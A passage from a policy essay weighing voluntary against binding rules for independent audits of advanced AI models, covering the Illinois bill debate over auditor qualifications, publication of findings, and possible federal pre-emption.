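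The lack of settled standards is another argument for waiting. During the debate in Illinois, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added rules on who could conduct audits. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that the law would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety. That concern is reasonable, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and a law that favoured one auditor's approach could entrench a poor method.

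Another objection was that Illinois had broken with a plan for three states to start with the same framework. This matters to a company that must comply in all three, but less so if the other two require no audit, because the company then has only one set of audit rules to follow.

Voluntary terms are unreliable because the developer writes them and can change them or, as with Altman's pledge, fall short of them. An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the developer can then offer the work to a less demanding one. Competition between developers might help if customers rewarded the one with the strictest audits, but there is little sign of that so far.

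Outsiders may not know what the voluntary terms are. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the federal government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the government's reviewers have enough time or whether anyone will publish their findings.

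Binding terms also carry a risk, because a weak law can give a company an excuse to restrict its auditor. A developer that had been willing to let its auditor keep notes could point out that Illinois allows it to restrict them. A legislature can correct that now. Experts may need years to agree on how to test a model for deception, but a law could set a publication date, guarantee 20 working days and give the regulator an unredacted copy without waiting for that agreement, and leave the test methods to evaluators.

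The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so without changing the wording, developers would be legally required to commission audits but not to show them to anyone outside the company. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal audit rules are at least substantially equivalent. The four points would probably fail that test because they contain nothing about publication. But Congress could override the Illinois law altogether, which would remove the only binding publication requirement before the first audit.
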